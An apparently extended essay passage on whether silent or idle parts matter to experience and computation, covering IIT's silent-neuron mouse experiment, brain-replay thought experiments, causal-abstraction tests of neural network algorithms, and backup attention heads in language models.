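The first row comes closest to testing silent parts. The last row cannot distinguish IIT from neurorepresentationalism, under which background activity also matters as long as it affects other neurons.

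In a pilot study, firing in the visual cortex was statistically indistinguishable from zero only when the screen showed the grey background. Switching off the visual cortex significantly reduced firing in a connected area, the anterior cingulate cortex, only when the screen showed the noise pattern. The pilot therefore suggests that the three conditions are achievable, although it included only two mice.

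The researchers use a Bayes factor to decide when to stop collecting data. It compares how probable the data are if disabling the neurons impairs spatial experience with how probable they are if it does not. They stop testing a condition when the ratio rises above 3 or falls below 1/3, or after 21 sessions. They also require sessions from at least four mice. A laboratory at Columbia University is to repeat the experiment.

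Data collection was at an early stage when Takahashi and colleagues published their plan in February 2025. The collaboration does not appear to have published any findings from the experiment by October 2026, and the University of Amsterdam's project page lists none. INTREPID's other experiments, which do not involve disabling silent neurons, study how people perceive space around blind spots and whether actively looking helps an image return to awareness.

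Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024) report in *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition* that these neurons can be recruited to enhance perception. A theory based on activity can easily explain this effect, because recruiting a silent neuron makes it active. The experiment therefore does not test IIT's distinctive claim, which concerns neurons that remain silent.

### What the mice could show

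If the mice behave normally when their silent neurons are disabled, supporters of IIT could still explain the result. The light may not have reached every neuron. The experiment also leaves out the higher visual areas, whose unresponsive parts are too small to target reliably, and according to IIT these areas might maintain a coarser experience of space. Takahashi and colleagues therefore say that a null result should not count for or against a theory without other evidence. This weakens the test considerably, since they also class the prediction as a core one that IIT makes with high confidence. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to distinguish a theory's core claims from its auxiliary assumptions, and how to combine results from different experiments into a measure of support for each theory.

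A positive result would also be difficult to interpret because a mouse licks only when motor neurons make its muscles move. If disabling silent neurons makes it lick left instead of right, some neurons must have fired differently, and a theory based on activity can look for the explanation there. As with Maudlin's severed synapse, identical firing throughout the brain would produce identical behaviour, so the mouse's behaviour could never confirm IIT's prediction in its purest form, that experience can change while all firing stays the same.

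The experiment tests a weaker form, in which firing in the visual cortex is nearly the same at first but leads to different behaviour later. IIT would deserve some credit for predicting the change when its rivals predicted none. However, firing that is statistically indistinguishable from zero may still include a few spikes, and a sceptic could ask whether losing them caused the change. The disabled neurons might also have started firing slightly later if the light had not stopped them.

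The light also alters the voltage across the disabled neurons' membranes. Unlike Maudlin's metal block, which touched nothing, it therefore changes the physical state of the brain even when it prevents no firing. Someone who thinks experience depends on present physical activity could accept that the mouse's experience changed and conclude only that the relevant activity includes more than firing.

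### Playing a brain's activity back

A thought experiment by Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, keeps the firing of a whole brain the same and removes the influence of its neurons on one another. It updates Zuboff's story of the scattered brain with techniques that neuroscientists already use on small numbers of cells. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while a device records the firing of every neuron in her brain. The device then plays the recording back:

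1. Electrodes force each neuron through its recorded changes in voltage and override every other influence on it. The neurons are still connected, but none of them affects when another fires.
2. Light blocks all the synapses in the brain. The firing stays the same, because the electrodes already control it.
3. Surgeons cut out the visual cortex and keep it alive, and the device goes on playing the recording into both pieces. With enough further cuts, the brain becomes a collection of scattered neurons.

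The participant presses the button every time because the device also controls her motor neurons. Gidon and colleagues ask at which step, if any, she stops seeing green.

Someone who thinks the right firing is enough for experience has no reason to say the experience stops at any step, so they must accept that scattered neurons can see green. If experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, it may last until the third step, when moving the tissue changes the field. If it depends on chemical events at the synapses, blocking those events could end it at the second step. IIT implies that the experience ends at the first step, because the electrodes prevent the neurons from affecting one another.

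Gidon and colleagues think that several other theories, including global workspace theory, give no clear reason to reject experience at any step. Global workspace theory says roughly that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and they argue that a replay could reproduce the pattern of broadcasting exactly. But broadcasting seems to require that some neurons affect others, and during the replay no neuron affects another. A computationalist who accepts the counterfactual requirement can also reject experience at the first step, because the electrodes, like the cartridges in Zuboff's story, would make the neurons fire whatever the other neurons did.

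Someone who requires the active parts of a brain to support the counterfactuals can say that the replay removes experience but that disabling silent neurons leaves it unchanged. During the recording, one neuron's firing makes another fire, whereas during the replay the electrodes make both fire, so the replay changes what actually happens. Disabling a neuron that was going to stay silent is more like Bishop's deletions, which remove only what a robot would have done in other circumstances.

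Gidon and colleagues defend the opposite answer by comparing the brain with the heart. If we recorded the activity of heart cells and played it back, the heart would still pump blood, even if its cells no longer affected one another. They ask why consciousness should be different. The comparison helps only if experience is like pumping, which depends on what the cells do to the blood. A computationalist thinks experience is more like multiplying, and a calculator that always displays 42 does not multiply.

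Gidon and colleagues also suggest that the replay could become a decisive experiment, but it is hard to see how anyone would interpret the result. The participant's report is part of the recording, so it would be the same whether or not she experienced a green light. If the replayed firing left the usual traces in her memory, she would also remember a green light afterwards in either case.

They look for more practical evidence in visual prostheses, which stimulate the visual cortex of blind people with electrodes and can make them see spots of light or even colours. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, controlling more of the cortex in this way might eventually reduce what the person sees instead of improving it. The person could still answer questions, because the electrodes don't control the rest of the brain. But, as in Mallah's partial brain, the answers will be the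 usual ones if the rest of the brain receives the usual signals, so a different answer would be evidence that the signals differed.

### Why this would not settle what counts as computing

Suppose that, despite these difficulties, researchers became confident that disabling silent neurons changes what a mouse experiences. If they could rule out changes such as the altered voltages as the cause, this would be strong evidence against the view that only what actually happens can matter to experience. But it would not show that experience depends on computation. According to IIT, experience depends on the causal structure of the physical parts, which can differ between two machines that run the same program. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) accordingly places computation and intrinsic causal structure at different levels of description. Silent neurons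 could matter because they are part of that causal structure, rather than because they help determine which program the brain runs.

The counterfactual requirement on computing would survive even if disabling silent neurons made no difference to experience. Nobody in the dispute denies that disabling part of the visual cortex changes how it would respond to other stimuli. The researchers could check this by showing the mouse a patch where the disabled neurons normally respond and seeing whether they stay silent. On Chalmers's condition, such a loss can change which machine table the cortex satisfies, even if the mouse's experience stays the same. Maudlin accepts that the computation can change while experience does not, and uses this against computationalism.

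People can disagree about how to describe the cortex's computation on trials where the disabled neurons would have stayed silent anyway. One person may say that the cortex carries out the same computation whether or not those neurons are disabled, and another that disabling them removes part of the machinery the computation needs. They could still agree on how every neuron actually fired, how each would have responded to any other stimulus, and what the mouse experiences.

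## Whether intervention tests can single out a trained network's algorithm

Researchers have much better access to an artificial neural network than to a mouse's brain. They can read the activity of every unit at every step, change it precisely, and run the network again from the same starting point. If interventions can ever reveal which computation a system carries out, they should do so in these networks.

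In a simple network, the artificial neurons, or units, form a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity in the previous layer and applies a rule, such as replacing a negative total with 0. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. Nobody chooses the procedure it uses to reach them, so researchers have to propose an algorithm and test whether the network implements it.

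### Causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) base such a test on causal abstraction. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value.

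Call the network *L* and the algorithm *H*, and write Run(*L*) for the values that all the network's variables end up with. We need a function τ that translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and a function ω that pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>).

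Intervening on the network and then translating the result (the left side) must always give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm (the right side).

In the strictest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units and no unit belongs to two groups, though some units can be left out. This is close to Chalmers's condition that each component of a state occupy a separate physical region.

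### A network that compares pairs

Psychologists sometimes show a person or an animal two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both contain matching objects, or neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can succeed at this, but pigeons have not. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. With four inputs A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, it has three steps:

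- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are the same, and otherwise 0.
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are the same, and otherwise 0.
- The answer C is 1 ("alike") if B1 and B2 are the same, and otherwise 0 ("unlike").

Geiger and his co-authors give a small hand-built network for the same task. Its first layer has four units:

*h*1 = max(0, *x*1 − *x*2),  *h*2 = max(0, *x*2 − *x*1),
*h*3 = max(0, *x*3 − *x*4),  *h*4 = max(0, *x*4 − *x*3).

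The sum *h*1 + *h*2, which we can call *p*, is the size of the difference within the first pair, and *h*3 + *h*4, or *q*, is the size of the difference within the second. The next layer calculates max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit combines these four numbers:

*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)).

We read an output of 0 as "alike" and anything higher as "unlike".

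| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Unlike |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Unlike |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Alike |

The paper's text appears to give the last two weights as +0.99, without the minus sign. In that case, *y* would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would get the bottom row wrong. A weight of exactly −1 would not work either, because *y* would be 0 in every row.

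To match the network to the algorithm, we pair B1 with the units *h*1 and *h*2, and count B1 as 1 when the two units have equal values. We pair B2 with *h*3 and *h*4 in the same way, and ignore the second layer.

We can then test the match with an interchange intervention, which sets part of a system to the value it takes on another input. We run the network on a "source" input and record the part we are interested in. Then we run it on a "base" input, but replace that part's activity with the recorded activity and let the rest of the network carry on. Here the base is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0:

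| Run | *h*1, *h*2 | *h*3, *h*4 | *y* | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | Unlike | Unlike |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | Unlike | Unlike |
| Base, with *h*1 and *h*2 (or B1) from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | Alike | Alike |

Both ordinary runs output "unlike", but after the swap the network outputs "alike", as the algorithm does when we make the matching change to B1. Researchers repeat this with many bases and sources and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This network scores 100% because its later layers depend on the inputs only through *p* and *q*. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50%.

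Interchanges can also rule out an algorithm that gives the right output for every input. Suppose a network takes two positive numbers, calculates max(0, *x*1 − *x*2), max(0, *x*2 − *x*1) and *x*1 + *x*2, and outputs half their total, which is always the larger number. A natural description is that the network checks which number is larger and then passes that one on. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this description as an abstraction of the network, with the first two units recording which number is larger.

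However, the description seems to fail under an interchange. Suppose the base is 4 and 2, the source is 1 and 6, and we copy the first two units from the source. According to the description, these units indicate that the second number is larger, so the network should output the base's second number, 2. But the network adds 0, 5 and 6, halves the total and outputs 5.5. A different algorithm, which adds the sum of the two numbers to the difference between them and halves the result, correctly predicts 5.5.

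### Rotating the activity before matching it

Unlike these hand-built networks, trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many units and use each unit for several pieces. Geiger and his co-authors report that an earlier study could not match a trained network for the pairs task to the obvious algorithm by treating groups of units as variables. If each variable in an algorithm had to correspond to its own separate group of units, trained networks would implement hardly any of the algorithms people propose for them.

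A small example from *Causal Abstraction* shows how mixed-up information can still have a simple structure. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, set the activity of two units:

*y*1 = 0.94*x*1 + 0.34*x*2,  *y*2 = −0.34*x*1 + 0.94*x*2.

This turns the point (*x*1, *x*2) through 20 degrees. The output unit calculates 1.28*y*1 + 0.60*y*2, which works out to *x*1 + *x*2. It gives 1 only if this sum is 2, so the network computes AND.

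Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and we want to change only the first to 1, using activity from a run on 1 and 1. If we copy *y*1, the two units hold 1.28 and 0.94. The output unit then receives a total of 2.20 and gives 0, although AND should now give 1. But if we rotate the activity from both runs back through 20 degrees, copy the first coordinate and rotate the result forward again, the units hold 1.28 and 0.60, the total is 2, and the output is correctly 1.

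In a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method of learning it, distributed alignment search:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of coordinates for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Start with some rotation. Run the network on a base and a source, rotate the layer's activity in both runs, copy one variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
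3. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the matching change.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to make the correct answer more probable, leaving the network's own weights alone. Repeat this for a great many bases and sources.
5. Measure the accuracy on swaps that played no part in the adjustments.

An alignment map is a function that translates a network's activity into the variables of an algorithm. With rotations as alignment maps, the search found perfect matches for variables that recorded whether two things were equal or whether one word entailed another. The entailment variables divided further into representations of the individual words, but the equality variables did not. A perfect match for a variable therefore did not establish how the network computed that variable's value. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapted the method to the language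 model Alpaca, partly by learning how many coordinates to use for each variable.

### What an unrestricted map can do

If we may rotate the activity before testing it, we need to know which other transformations are allowed. A second circuit for the pairs task, also from Geiger and his co-authors, shows why this matters. One of its variables, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. So D1 has no influence on the output, much like the pointer on the front of the lever machine.

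Replacing D1 with its value from another input doesn't change the answer, so the circuit fails a direct test for the obvious algorithm. But D1 and D2 are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so we can read B1 from D1 and B2 from whether D1 equals D2. Under this translation, setting B1 to 1 means holding D1 at 1 and rewiring D2 so that it indicates only whether the second pair matches. Every intervention on the obvious algorithm has a counterpart of this kind, so the circuit passes the translated test. Geiger et al. expect many people to feel strongly that the circuit still does not carry out that algorithm.

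Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen almost everywhere. If we place no limit on the alignment map, except that it must be reversible and work layer by layer, then a network matches *every* algorithm for the task it performs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for sentences or digital images.
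- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that would lead to it.
- The network is big enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

None of these is very demanding. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and we ignore rounding.

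The pairs task illustrates the main idea of the proof. We read each input as a binary number, so the base 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13 and the source 1, 0, 0, 0 is 8. We let the alignment map turn the layer's activity on input 13 into the coordinates (13, 13, 13), its activity on input 8 into (8, 8, 8), and so on. The first coordinate stands for B1, the second for B2, and the third is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can work out from it the value its variable should have.

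Swapping the first coordinate gives (8, 13, 13). No ordinary run produces this combination, so we can choose which pattern of activity it translates back into. The obvious algorithm requires the answer "alike", so we pick a pattern that makes the rest of the network output "alike".

Another algorithm for the task copies A1 in its first step and does everything else in a single second step. If the first coordinate stands for that copy, the swap should leave the answer as "unlike", because A1 is 1 in both inputs. We then translate (8, 13, 13) into a pattern that leads to "unlike" instead. The network is the same in both cases. There are always enough patterns, because activity varies continuously, while the possible swaps can be listed one by one.

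So the alignment map already contains the result of every swap, just as the labels on Searle's wall would have to contain all the word processing. But Putnam's mapping fitted only a single run, while the alignment map satisfies counterfactuals about both a system's inputs and its inner parts. Many philosophers had hoped that requiring this would be enough to stop triviality arguments. Chalmers could still object that the three coordinates are not separate regions, since each depends on the whole layer, but the same is true of the coordinates we get from a harmless rotation.

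### Matching a network that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, starting with a version of the pairs task in which each object is a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units until it was more than 99% accurate, then tested three algorithms: one that computes both comparisons first, one that computes only the first pair's comparison as a separate step, and one that starts by copying the first object.

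They compared three types of alignment map. The simplest used the units as they were, the second rotated the activity, and the third was a reversible neural network, which could transform the activity in complicated, nonlinear ways. Each search used 1.28 million swaps for training and 10,000 others for the final test.

With rotations, the accuracy of the first two algorithms fell considerably in the third layer. Someone using only rotations might have concluded that the network makes its comparisons early and no longer keeps them in a usable form by the end. With the more powerful maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored above 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

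The third algorithm scored about 50% with every map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists for it too. Sutter and colleagues found that the powerful map fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy but never exceeded 55% on the full set. They conclude that the map was probably too small to hold all the necessary answers. Geiger and his co-authors cite these experiments as evidence that the required interventions are very hard to learn, but the experiments support that claim only for the third algorithm.

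Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models. In the indirect object task, a sentence mentions two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after a phrase like "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with the other name. They tested an algorithm with one inner variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. They used four models from the public Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the two largest models learn the task.

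For each model they intervened on half the coordinates of the middle layer and trained the alignment map on two passes through a million swaps. The learned maps reached 100% accuracy in randomly weighted models of every size. The theorem assumes that the network gets the task right, so it does not cover these models, which cannot complete the sentences. Every test includes a swap, so the activity always passes through the map before the model answers, and the map can learn to make up for what the model cannot do.

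The result varied somewhat when the researchers repeated the experiment with five other versions of the largest model, which differed in their random starting weights. One version never learned the task, and the researchers found no good map for another, possibly because they had not tuned the search enough.

In the main experiment, the training and test swaps used different sentences but the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, the powerful map no longer worked on the largest model with random weights. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. So the map for the random model apparently relied on features of particular names, while the map for the trained model used something that applied to names in general.

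### Several algorithms for one network

Even without such extreme maps, an intervention test may not single out one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues report that Maxime Méloux and his co-authors had already shown in 2025 that several algorithms can match one network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of the same network.

A network can match more than one algorithm without the algorithms conflicting. Any network that works out both comparisons in the pairs task also matches the algorithm that mentions only the first comparison, because that algorithm leaves out a variable. The problem arises when two algorithms at a similar level of detail imply different steps.

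Sutter and colleagues also tested a task with two such rival algorithms. The network receives three pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the first or last pair matches, and separately whether the middle pair does. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but interchanges can distinguish them. When the test was restricted to rotations, the second algorithm scored higher, and the first algorithm's score fell towards 50% in the later layers. So a restricted test can favour one algorithm over another that computes the same function, although the result depends on the restriction.

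When a network matches an algorithm imperfectly, we can either treat the mismatch as an error or propose a more complicated algorithm that accounts for it. Suppose a trained network follows the obvious algorithm for the pairs task except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as the same. Strictly, it implements a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception. Geiger and his co-authors suggest that the simpler algorithm might still explain more, especially if the network's surroundings tend to correct the exception as an error. The exception is also an error only relative to the simpler algorithm, since the network follows the complicated one perfectly. Similarly, if a proposed algorithm reaches 99% accuracy, the remaining 1% may be noise, or the algorithm may be wrong about those cases.

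### Restricting the map

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation of 16 units has only 120 adjustable numbers, so it cannot store a separate answer for each of a million swaps, and the theorem does not apply to it. Another reason to use linear maps is that each unit in the next layer starts by forming a weighted sum, so the network can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Geiger and his co-authors list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks in which researchers looked for variables this way.

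However, networks need not store everything linearly. Geiger and his colleagues describe small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that learned to repeat a series of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the series as a size, so the symbols were nested like the layers of an onion and a rotation cannot separate them. Geiger and his colleagues know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores this way, but they expect that researchers will have to allow for more complicated shapes. They cite 2026 work by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues on the shapes that models naturally form.

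A test that assumes networks store variables linearly is also circular. A failed match could mean either that the network does not use the algorithm or that it stores the variables in some other way. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is a separate reason to expect linear storage.

Another option is to allow complicated maps but count their complexity against them. In the largest Pythia model, an alignment map with eight layers was nearly perfect before training began and at every stage afterward. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy tracked the model's performance much more closely than the eight-layer map's did. One possible reading is that the model gradually came to implement the algorithm, and that the map it needed became simpler as it did so.

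Because rotations followed the model's performance so closely, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the model stores the relevant information linearly, but they admit that they cannot support this intuition with a formal argument. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the rotations themselves may have contributed to the score. Researchers had the same difficulty earlier with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activity. They suggested checking how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, measuring how long a description it required, or reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, but never agreed on a standard. A measure of complexity can rank the maps, but researchers must still decide how much complexity to allow.

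### Predicting new cases

Geiger and his co-authors prefer to accept the theorem's conclusion. On their minimal account, a network implements every algorithm that some allowed map can match to it, even if every map is allowed. They point out that such a map gives perfect control in principle, because for every change to the algorithm there is a change to the network with the matching effect. But most of these algorithms lack explanatory value, which Geiger and his co-authors judge mainly by whether an algorithm helps us predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

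Suppose a child succeeds at the pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this with the obvious algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect success with pairs of arrows too, since only the objects have changed. If the child fails, our explanation was wrong or covered less than we thought. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues obtained similar results with language models in 2025. Variables they had located with linear maps helped predict a model's behavior on altered versions of a task, such as deciding whether a price lies between two others when the prices are in Turkish lira.

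The experiment with new names supports this approach. Researchers could tell a trained model from one with random weights by accuracy on new names, but not by accuracy on familiar ones. This works only if they fix the map before they see the new cases, since otherwise they could always find another map that fits those too. Copeland similarly ruled out labels invented after the fact.

The test objects in the pairs experiments were also new, though, in that the researchers had generated them separately, and maps for networks with random weights still scored over 80%. The names made a difference because they were a new *kind* of case, and no rule fixes in advance how different the new cases must be. Two algorithms might also agree on every new case that anyone thinks of trying.

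An algorithm can also predict a network's behaviour well without generalising well. If a network has memorised its training examples, an algorithm that looks up stored answers should predict its behaviour best, including its failures on unfamiliar inputs. Geiger and his co-authors note evidence that networks sometimes memorise first and gradually replace the stored answers with a general method. During the change, one algorithm might best predict the network's behaviour on familiar inputs and another on new ones.

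Geiger and his co-authors accept that a good explanation depends partly on the goals and background knowledge of the people who want it. An engineer who wants to know how a model will handle prices in lira can accept this, but a computationalist cannot use it, or the appeal to context, to work out which of a network's many algorithms matters to pain.

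## Backup and unused components in trained networks

Maudlin's Olympia was imaginary, but trained networks contain parts that somewhat resemble its blocked copies of Klara. When researchers remove the parts of a language model that seem to do a job, other parts sometimes do it instead. Some models also have large components that do not run for most words. We can therefore apply the positions on idle machinery to real systems.

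### Heads that take over

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens. Each head "attends" to earlier tokens by giving them different weights, and copies information mainly from those with the most weight. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

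Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model does the indirect object task. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 points higher than the wrong one. The last step seemed to depend on three "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and raise its score.

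Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers to see whether they had missed any heads with the same role. They replaced each head's output with its average output on sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The gap between the two scores fell by only 5%, because other heads now raised the score of the right name. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name.

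Backup components may come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later layer then contributed more to the score of the model's favoured answer. Some late layers that normally lower that score also lowered it less. Compensation was strongest when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, where these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

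Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several families of models as they processed ordinary text. They measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the drop in that score after the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the removal.

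Rescaling produces some of this repair without any other part taking over. Before a transformer scores the next token, it rescales its total activity to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. Suppose the right token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rest grows by 2% when the head is removed. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the score drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of the repair they found.

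Components that normally lower an answer's score can also compensate when other components are removed. In GPT-2 small, the name movers raise the score of a name and two other heads lower it. When the name movers are removed, those heads lower it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair on the indirect object task to the two heads. They are active in the ordinary run, unlike Olympia's stopped copies. The same paper found that the backup name movers work by a different mechanism.

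### Why removing one part can mislead

A part may contribute to a result even if removing it makes little difference. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with an old example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock instead breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw prevents his from having its effect, which is called pre-emption.

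We can build both cases, and an ordinary one, from two parts called A and B:

| Arrangement | B's signal in the intact network | Output, intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both send 1, but the output cannot exceed 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sends 1, and B sends 1 only if A is silent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each sends 0.5, and the output is the sum | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

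Removing one component at a time accurately measures each component's contribution only when their effects are additive. It also cannot distinguish overdetermination, where B is active, from pre-emption, where B is inactive. To tell them apart, we have to measure B's signal.

Mueller treats backup heads as a case of pre-emption and says that removing single parts would reveal the main part but miss the backup. Removing the main part reveals it only if the backup is imperfect. In the second row of the table, where the backup is perfect, removing A changes nothing either. In real models, the backup usually compensates only partly, so removing an important head has some effect, but a smaller one than the head's contribution. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model and thought that effects in networks are usually additive.

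Removal can also miss parts that matter only through other parts. An early part of a network can affect a later part that matters to the answer, even though removing the early part would not change the answer. Similarly, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and survives because he ducks, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller traced what fed into a component that continues number sequences in Pythia 70M, a small language model, and found components for individual numbers and for lists of numbers that a previous search for effects on the answer had left out.

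One remedy is to remove several parts at once, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form more than 10⁴³ possible sets. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid most of this search by starting from known heads. They remove the three name movers, then remove each of the other 141 heads in turn, and rank these heads by how much more their removal matters than in the intact model. A documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. For the best method that used only the intact model, the figure was 67%. They also cite Chen and co-authors (2025), who recovered redundant pathways by combining two tests, one that puts the wrong activity into a working network and one that puts the right activity into a disrupted network.

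### Weakly active or truly idle

The backup heads that Gong and colleagues call dormant already do some work in the intact model, according to their measurements. On their sentences, the gap between the right and wrong names was 2.57 in the intact model and 2.29 after they removed the name movers. The eight backup heads together contributed 0.57 to the gap before the removal (about 0.07 each on average) and 1.68 afterwards (about 0.21 each). Their contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the name movers, whereas a copy of Klara is either stopped or running.

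A perfectly dormant backup is possible in principle, and Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of the intact model might not distinguish it from a useless part. Suppose part A sends 1, part B sends max(0, 1 − 2A), and part C always sends 0. B and C are both silent, and slightly changing A's signal affects neither. Removing B or C changes nothing. But if we remove A, B sends 1 and C still sends 0.

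Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component that seems to switch on as a backup is usually continuing to do what it always did. They had four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it stated. They then adjusted the main neurons to varying degrees, using a scale on which 1 is a neuron's ordinary value, −1 is its value on the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between.

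Setting a neuron to 0 to "remove" it can push it further towards "false" on this scale than a false statement does. Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The halfway point is 6, so setting the neuron to 0 puts it at −1.5 on the scale, while the false statement puts it at −1. If the two values were 10 and 8, setting the neuron to 0 would put it at −9.

At each setting λ, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict, by replacing each unit's activity with its activity on the paired statement. Of the 81 units that the main neurons could affect, 68 responded roughly in a straight line for settings between −1 and 1:

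contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the main neurons, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to them. The value of γ was negative for 52 units, so they counteracted the main neurons.

Suppose a unit has an "own" value of 1 and a γ of −3. It contributes −2 in the ordinary run, where λ is 1, but 1 when λ is 0 and 4 when λ is −1. The unit responds in the same way throughout, even though its contribution changes sign when the main neuron fails. Now suppose "own" is 2 and γ is −2. In the ordinary run, two influences pass through the unit and cancel out, so it contributes nothing, and replacing its activity would make it look idle.

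This explanation seems right for many cases of self-repair, though the evidence is narrow. It comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose units whose outputs affect words about truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. Their results also don't rule out parts like B in the example above, which stay inactive until the main signal falls below some level.

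### What belongs to the computation

Neither Maudlin nor Chalmers wrote about attention heads, and the studies of backup heads do not discuss the positions on idle machinery. The verdicts below therefore apply each position to a case its defenders did not consider.

Someone who counts only what actually happens as part of the computation would include the backup heads for the small contribution they make in the ordinary run. What they would have done without the name movers belongs to a different run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the part responsible for an output is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal. On this view, the part that acts is responsible for the intact network's output.

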